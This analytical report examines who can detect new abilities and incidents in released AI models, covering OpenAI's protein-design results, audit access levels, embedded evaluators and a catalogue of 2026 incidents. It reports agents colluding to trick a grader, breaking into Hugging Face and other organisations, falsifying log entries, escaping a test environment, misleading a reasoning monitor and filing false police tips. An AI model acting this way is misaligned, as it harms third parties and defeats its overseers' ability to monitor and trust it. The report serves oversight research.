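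A finding published after a model's release may have been made before it. On 24 November 2026, a week after the launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. Scientists normally use specialised AI models for this work. The timing makes the ability look as if it surfaced only after release.

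However, Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the laboratory tests used a version of GPT-6.2 from before its launch. That version could have been used after the launch too, but OpenAI and its partner Onava tested over 1,000 proteins, which they could hardly have made, tested and written up in seven days. So OpenAI was almost certainly studying the ability before it released GPT-6.2, and the public learned of it afterwards.

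The answer is less clear for the older models. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and an unreleased research model, and that performance improved with each generation. It gives no dates for those tests, so OpenAI may have found a weaker form of the ability in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 after customers had them. An earlier report by outside testers, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), says that the model excelled at tasks such as carrying out protein-design workflows when OpenAI's biological content filters were switched off. Carrying out a workflow is a different skill from working out a protein's shape by reasoning, but that result would have been a good reason to test for the reasoning skill too.

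The strongest laboratory evidence concerns *minibinders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated their shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN supplied the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences for binders whose shapes were already known, and 123 of 296 attached.

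All of these figures come from an OpenAI preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though these depend on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand. The models also predict the shape of a whole protein poorly. HeadTopics reports that, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, GPT-6.2 0.26 and the research model 0.38, against 0.93 for the specialised ESMFold2. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research, described the work as a proof of principle, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

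Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI's best reply is that 38 of the 123 successful sequences matched the original at only 30–50% of positions, and that some of the shapes had never been published. That makes simple copying unlikely, though many binders to these well-studied targets have been published.

In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, outside researcher Tu (2026) ran a cleaner test of what models know about proteins. Tu gave models the beginning of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the protein's amino acids shuffled. Shuffling changes only the order of the amino acids, so a model that does better on the real protein must have learned something about that order. The protein had to be little-studied because the sequences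 of well-known proteins appear in ordinary text.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the real proteins but failed on the shuffled ones. Fable 5.2 beat every open specialised model in the comparison. Tu and a collaborator later added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative. The Claude models still predicted them. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of the ability. That slightly weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's designs came from memorised sequence databases, although a model can also learn about proteins from papers.

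Tu tested the Claude models after their release and found an ability that users had not known about. If he is right about the cause, though, the ability came from training data that Anthropic chose, and Anthropic may have expected it. His evidence for the cause is indirect because it comes from the models' answers.

Other researchers soon tried to check the finding. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) repeated the next-amino-acid test on a subsample and added three small tests, using the two Claude models, an earlier Claude model and one of Google's Gemini models. In one test, the models had to predict whether an enzyme would still work after a single amino acid was changed. A model that only recognises the protein's family will probably get this wrong, because the altered sequence is almost identical to the working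 one.

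## Who has the access, the data and the skill to detect them

Tu needed only ordinary access to show that the Claude models had learned something about protein sequences. He would have had to search Anthropic's training data, which outsiders cannot see, to find out where they had learned it. Although Anthropic has that data, the public learned of the ability from Tu.

Anyone trying to detect a new ability needs access to the model, which may mean ordinary use, use with the safeguards switched off, or possession of the weights. They also need usage records, training data and incident reports. They need the technical skill to build harnesses and fine-tune models, and enough knowledge of the subject to tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one. OpenAI, for example, needed laboratory tests to learn whether its models' proteins attached to anything. Whoever discovers the ability must also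 be free to talk about it and have some reason to.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access, using terms from software testing. *Black-box* access means sending requests and reading the answers, which any customer can do. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access means being able to examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and to fine-tune the model. A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run their analyses there, which the paper calls *de facto white-box* access. *Outside-the-box* access means having information about the model, such as its training data, its documentation and the results of internal tests.

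"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than black-box access, and one reason it gives is that a black-box tester cannot separate the model from the filters around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 40% of its attempts, but its safeguards let through only 2% of such requests. A tester with the safeguards off would see about 40 successes in 100 requests. A tester with an ordinary account would succeed 0.8% of the time, and would have a 45% chance of seeing no successes in 100 requests. Real safeguards don't block at random, so the ordinary tester's results would depend heavily on how the requests were worded.

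Developers train their models to withhold harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples almost entirely undid that training. A tester who cannot fine-tune a model therefore cannot tell whether an ability is gone or only suppressed.

Testers who have the weights can also find weaknesses faster, because they can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a particular answer instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that people would be unlikely to try. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working out such prompts on open-weight models and then using them on the closed ones.

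White-box access could also provide evidence that something is absent, which is very hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for signs of this in the model's answers, but white-box access also lets them train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier cannot tell whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't using that information.

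*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the necessary minimum and describing its advantages. Auditors can easily query a model repeatedly, the method works with any model design, and the results show how the system would behave in practice.

Ordinary access is often enough to find new abilities, as it was for Kojima and colleagues. But it is a poor basis for saying that a model *cannot* do something, and the case for deeper access is strongest there. The benefits of deeper access are still partly unproven. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internal activity are imperfect, and three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and stands to gain from deeper access.

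### The blind auditing experiment

A 2025 Anthropic experiment tested the value of access. Researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with the programs that rate answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

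Rao and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about data in particular, quoting an account in which success "relied heavily" on samples of the training data. This is plausible because the training data contained documents describing the behaviour the teams were looking for. But the fourth team also lacked the weights, so its failure doesn't show whether the data or the weights mattered more. It was also only one team, and the objective was a propensity the researchers had planted.

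The lesson probably carries over to capabilities that come from training data. If Anthropic trained its models on protein sequences, a search of the data would quickly show it. A search would help much less with an ability that depends on a harness somebody built after release.

### Why companies limit access

Companies limit outside access mainly to protect their weights, their trade secrets and their customers' privacy.

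The security concern is that giving more people access to a model creates more ways for it to leak. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work without taking the weights away, either by writing tests against a mock version of the model and submitting them to run on the real one, or by working at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Remote access could still expose the weights, because some internal measurements would allow an outsider to reconstruct them.

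Trade secrets are a harder problem. According to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in October 2026 as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Casper and colleagues reply that employees are probably the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. That is a fair point about who might leak secrets, but it doesn't settle what evaluators may publish, because the same fact, such as how a company trained a model, can be both a commercial secret and the best explanation of what the model can do.

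Privacy is the strongest reason to keep usage records from outsiders. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Privacy is a much weaker reason to stop evaluators from studying the weights or switching off the safeguards.

At the start of 2026, most outsiders still had only black-box access, and the developer decided who got more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the exceptions, including tests by the American and British government institutes and pilots with METR and Apollo. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The deepest adds white-box access and more than 20 working days for testing. Researchers had found white-box access the most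 useful kind for uncovering harmful behaviour in open models, but no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model.

### Three kinds of information after release

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator would not know what people do with it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information that appears after release into three kinds. *Model integration and usage information* covers which companies have built a model into their products, in which industries, and how much they use it. Hosts usually hold this. *Application usage information* covers what people do with a particular product, including which tools it uses, and the company that built the product usually holds it. *Impact and incident information* covers effects on people and society. No single organisation naturally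 holds it, and it comes from incident reports, surveys of the people affected, and statistics such as employment figures.

Suppose a company sells a telephone assistant that books appointments, and some of its customers discover that it can talk bank staff into resetting passwords. The host sees that one company's traffic has doubled. The seller has transcripts of polite calls to banks. The banks see a rise in stolen accounts. Nobody has clear evidence of a new ability until somebody combines these three sources of information, so Stein and colleagues want governments to link them.

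One company can hold more than one kind of information about a model. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the product, so it can follow a conversation from the user's request to the model's answer. In other cases, different companies hold different parts of the information. Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. The combined information is rarely public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that researchers often have to rely on voluntary reports, surveys and public registers to work out where companies use AI models.

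Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' complaints about this. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with 33 staff from US federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a wider consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and the extracts from the papers by theme. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes. The study shows which problems worry practitioners, but not how common each problem is. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the current arrangements for outside evaluators began.

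Two of the gaps they found concern visibility. Outsiders cannot see a model's data, components or reasoning, and the industry has no settled way of sharing information. Participants did not know what developers, hosts and deployers should tell each other, or when. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the deployer finds out and tells it. Employers have a similar problem when staff use AI through personal accounts the employer never sees. The report leaves open who should do the monitoring.

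### Developers, hosts and deployers

The developer has the most access and data. It holds the weights, the training data and its own test results, and it can switch off the safeguards and search the usage records of its products. Its staff also use new models before anyone else does. It is therefore well placed to notice abilities that come from training and those that show up across many conversations.

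A developer sees much less of what happens outside its own servers. Some business customers' contracts forbid it to keep their data, and it may have no records of use on another company's cloud. Even where it has records, they cover only the model's part of the work, as in the GTG-1002 case.

A developer also has mixed motives, because a useful new ability is worth advertising but a dangerous one may bring bad publicity and expensive safeguards. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

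Employees may know more than the company publishes, but they can lose their jobs for speaking. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, that fear could keep a finding inside the company even if nobody has told employees to stay silent.

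A host processes every request on its machines and knows which customer sent it. It might be the first to notice a customer whose requests suddenly arrive faster than a person could type, or whose agents start running for hours. But users and application developers often expect the host not to look at the content. Stein and colleagues note that it might still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring. A host that didn't develop the model usually has no training data and no record of the tests before release, so it has no baseline. It also has little commercial reason to search the model for new abilities.

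Deployers see the whole task. A company that sells software to structural engineers, for example, has the drawings, the model's calculations and the engineers' corrections, and it employs people who can judge them. It is likely to be the first to see an ability that depends on its harness, because it built it. But it cannot examine the model's internals or other companies' products, and if results suddenly improve, it may not know whether its own work or an unannounced update caused the change.

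Many deployers also lack the technical staff to investigate. One workshop participant warned of "blind spots and overconfidence" in organisations without enough AI experts. A deployer that gets more out of a model than its competitors has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models by agreement. METR, one such evaluator, publishes a list of its work. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. The list does not describe any of this work as a search for new abilities in a model already on sale.

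On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. The Reuters investigation found that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

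On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

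Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models from evaluators. It fears that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share the design when the stakes justify it. The lack of customer data probably hinders the detection of new abilities more, because the METR team can question staff and study training but cannot read the customer conversations in which a new ability might first appear.

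OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, as one of the first outside groups to do so with closed models. Publication terms vary, and Apollo can report what its staff learn from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

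The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the four evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed employees also see the agreements as a retreat, while OpenAI presents them as a first phase and says that the evaluators will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data.

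The criticism of scope is convincing, and it applies even more to capabilities. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards in models during training and internal use, which is work on propensity, mostly before release. The agreements could still help indirectly, since evaluators who study a training run may notice abilities. But nobody has asked them to look for what customers might get a released model to do.

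The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his objection, since six people could not read even one of the samples that Anthropic's own tool analysed for outside institutions.

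Evaluators' independence depends partly on money. METR's *Featured Research* page says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the same weakness in earlier audits, where the developer often chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of negative results.

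### Government institutes

Government institutes have two advantages over private evaluators. They don't depend on AI companies for income, and they can draw on specialists in fields such as weapons and intelligence. But the UK's AI Security Institute gets its access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. AISI could not open an account after the launch because only approved partners could use the model. It had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

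Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic launched further models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that the developers were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

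On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing a US policy that had required White House approval first. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

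An interruption before release also makes detection afterwards harder. If an institute has never tested a model with its safeguards off, it has no baseline for judging whether an ability discovered six months later is new or was there at release. Institutes also see few usage records. Stein and colleagues suggest extending the voluntary agreements to cover data from after release.

Institutes need nobody's permission to test open-weight models, such as the DeepSeek models that CAISI evaluated.

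### Researchers, users and people affected

Independent researchers usually have ordinary access to closed models and full access to open ones. They often have subject knowledge that a developer's testers lack, as Tu did with little-studied proteins, and an unexpected result helps their careers. They are probably the group most likely to publish an unwelcome finding. The cost of a thorough search limits them, and so does the risk that a company will suspend their accounts for testing dangerous abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that a few well-resourced organisations still do most of the rigorous outside evaluation.

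Because there are so many ordinary users, one of them will probably be the first to see a new ability that needs only a good prompt, but that user may not realise it is new. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a rare dialect and gets a good answer cannot tell whether the model failed the same task in testing or was never tested on it. Most users also have no particular reason to tell anyone. A few, such as fraudsters and hackers, search harder than most but have strong reasons to hide what they find.

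Affected outsiders include the bank in the telephone example and the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They have no access to the model and often don't know at first that one was involved. But they hold evidence nobody else has, such as the logs of the attacked computers, and have a strong motive to find out what happened. This evidence exists only after harm has occurred or nearly occurred.

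### What nobody can see in open-weight use

With a closed model, one company holds nearly all the evidence. Anyone can test an open-weight model as deeply as they like, but nobody has a full record of its use.

Who holds the usage data for an open-weight model depends on where people run it. Stein and colleagues explain that when a cloud company hosts the model, it still receives and processes the usage data. An application developer who rents bare servers becomes the host and keeps the records. If people run the model on their own hardware, the records exist only on their machines, if they keep any. The model's developer might count downloads, but one download can lead to a thousand copies or to none that anybody uses.

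Modified versions are even harder to track. Someone can fine-tune a downloaded model on hacking exercises or chemistry papers, build a harness for it and never publish the result. No one else would know that this version exists or what it can do. Rao and colleagues point out that monitoring even the published versions would take ongoing resources.

Outsiders can partly make up for this with worst-case fine-tuning of the public weights, which can show what someone could do with the model but not whether anyone has done it. When a model runs on private hardware, outsiders will usually first learn of a new ability because someone boasts about it, leaks it or is harmed by it.

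### The parties compared

The table gives the usual position at the end of 2026. Individual companies and agreements differ.

| Party | Access to the model | Data | Skill | Freedom and motive to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including the weights and use with safeguards off | Training data, internal tests, records of its own products | Strong technical skill; hires subject experts | Mixed motives; employees risk their jobs |
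| Host | Runs the model, but may have no right to study a closed one | Customers and volume of use; contents mostly private | Technical, but rarely applied to this | Bound by customers' privacy; little motive |
| Deployer | Ordinary use in its own harness; sometimes fine-tuning | Detailed records of its own product | Strong in its own subject | Often prefers to keep an advantage secret |
| Contracted evaluator | Deeper than ordinary, on terms the developer sets | Selected internal records; no customer data at Anthropic | Strong technical skill, but few people | Can usually publish, subject to redactions or approval |
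| Government institute | Before release by voluntary agreement; full for open weights | Its own test results; few usage records | Strong, including security specialists | Public duty to warn; depends on companies and allies |
| Independent researcher | Ordinary use; full for open weights | Public collections of conversations and tools | Often deep in one subject | Greatest freedom; gains from publishing |
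| Ordinary user | Ordinary use | Their own conversations | Varies; seldom knows what is new | Free to speak but little motive; criminals hide their finds |
| Affected outsider | None | Traces of the harm | Knows its own systems | Strong motive, but may not know that AI was involved |

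## Who noticed first in real cases

In the cases that became public in 2026, the party best placed to detect an event often wasn't the first to notice it. Each case has up to four dates: when the event happened, when somebody noticed something, when the developer understood that its model was responsible, and when the people affected found out. The first and last can be anywhere from a few days to more than a year apart.

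### Abilities that outsiders found in released models

In early 2026, users solved open mathematical problems with public models. Outsiders can readily detect new capabilities in mathematics because anyone with the training can check a proof without the developer's help.

Cipher solutions are also easy to check. According to thezvi, a pseudonymous user called Pliny, who paid $200 for a subscription, gave Claude Opus 5.5 one badly misspelled prompt asking it to attempt unsolved ciphers and mathematical problems every day. The model chose puzzles by Jean-François Bouchaudy, a French enthusiast who simulates historical cipher machines. By the second morning it had solved two that had been unsolved for months or years. Bouchaudy checked both answers and listed Pliny as the first and only solver. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for less than a month. However, few people may have tried these puzzles,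 so an older model might also have solved them if asked.

In October 2026 a group of outside researchers used ChatGPT to build a *full-chain exploit* of Google Chrome, a series of attacks that takes an intruder from a web page to control of the computer. It took them six days, and they claimed a $250,000 bug bounty. OpenAI already had evidence by July that its models could find unknown software flaws, because its own agents had done so during tests. The Chrome group added evidence that paying customers could get similar results from a public product. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the work the researchers did themselves, which was also the main dispute over GTG-1002.

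Outsiders can find propensities in the same way. On 23 October, while testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Cohere's account, reported by The Vanguard USA, the model listed the contents of the machine it was running on, then tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection. Cohere published its account within three days, and Alibaba had not responded by then.

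Cohere put the rate of upload attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so a tester who made 10,000 calls would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Critics said Cohere's method may have steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the first attempt happened without such steering, and it released the raw records so that others could try to reproduce the result. Cohere also sells its own models to governments and would gain if officials grew wary of free Chinese ones. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the most likely cause was a leftover from untidy training, and Cohere says only the laboratory that trained the model can settle the question. The upload attempt probably happened, but it is weak evidence of any intention to send data to China.

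### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected a break-in by an autonomous AI system, whereas most of the other cases come from training and testing inside AI companies. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes the intrusion into part of its infrastructure. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. They worked out what the intruder had done, but not which model it was or who was running it.

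OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange behaviour in a hacking test. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files OpenAI's agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

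In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes what happened on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had stopped the breach a week earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

OpenAI had also seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on duty traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a system failure, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, added restrictions and restarted its hacking tests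 on 7 July. The breach began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board that one of OpenAI's teams had seen.

### What METR's outside investigation found

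OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 full records of individual agents' work and a copy of the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they exchanged messages about how to trick the program that graded them. Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how that program worked.

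In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved, accounted for about 5% of the activity. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the rest. The more obvious finding concerns propensity, but the investigation also bears on capability. METR judged that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Testing each agent alone would have missed this. METR adds that, without further experiments, it's hard to say how difficult the milestones were.

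The investigators also found that the agents had added false entries to at least 96 of the records. The entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This makes such records less reliable for detecting new abilities.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May, and did not let METR examine OpenAI's own response. The dates of the early warnings therefore rest on OpenAI's account. METR could not run the internal model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It used roughly $400,000 of free model access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some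 judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, METR had most of the records and some conversations with staff. Anthropic has since signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR that covers records from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

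### What Anthropic found when it searched

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day staff had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. They notified the organisations on 27 July. The two they reached had not noticed the break-ins.

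One incident did set off an automatic defence. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic still had to tell the PyPI team where the package came from.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, so the discovery was partly due to outsiders asking for the data. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, because Claude's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted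 the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning misled the monitor too.

Anthropic may have known about this before July. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House asks whether anyone at the company or its testing partner had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and complains that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter did not address the question.

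The wider search also found less serious events. A Claude model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form submitted the real one instead. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) counts 20 incomplete US visa applications, none of which officials processed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece that cites a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), and told officials on 8 October 2026.

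On 18 July another test led a Claude model to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site's spam filter stopped it before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

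### Cases that reached the affected party late

Some organisations learned of incidents from the press. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* reports that an OpenAI system tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library in May, and that neither the university nor the state's justice department knew until a New York Times article in September. Google confirmed an incident of its own only after a press report.

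OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government heard about it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that collects press reports, describes another case. An independent report using data from the research group Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site between April and June. The press covered the report on 26 September.

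Parekh also describes the fastest detection by a developer. On 20 September an agent got out of its test environment and OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, although staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

### The cases compared

In the table, the delay is the time from the event until the affected party learned that an AI company's model was responsible. If no outside party was affected, it is the time until the public learned of the event. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

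| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Affected party or public knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User solves two cipher puzzles with Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn | The user | Not reported | When the user emailed the puzzles' author | Not reported |
| Researchers build a Chrome exploit with ChatGPT | October | The researchers | Not reported | When they claimed the bounty | Not reported |
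| Qwen model attempts an upload | 23 October | Cohere | No response by 26 October | 26 October | 3 days |
| Claude submits US visa forms | August 2025 and May | Anthropic | Late September | 8 October | About 14 months for the first 19, 5 for the last |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic | August | August or later | At least 6 months |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July, for the two reached | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
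| OpenAI agents flood a UN data site with requests | April to June | Outside researchers | Not reported | 26 September | 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI system tries to breach a university library | May | Not reported | Not reported | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents enter the Medicare portal | 18 June | Not reported | Not reported | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
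| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Spam filter, then Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| OpenAI agent leaves its test environment | 20 September | OpenAI | Within 15 minutes | By 26 September | 6 days or less |

Most of the delay came before the developer noticed. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. In its three July findings, the organisations heard within three days of the discovery, but about three months or more after the earliest break-in. Anthropic had the records, access and skill all along, and it needed about a day once it started looking. An earlier search would have helped much more than faster notification.

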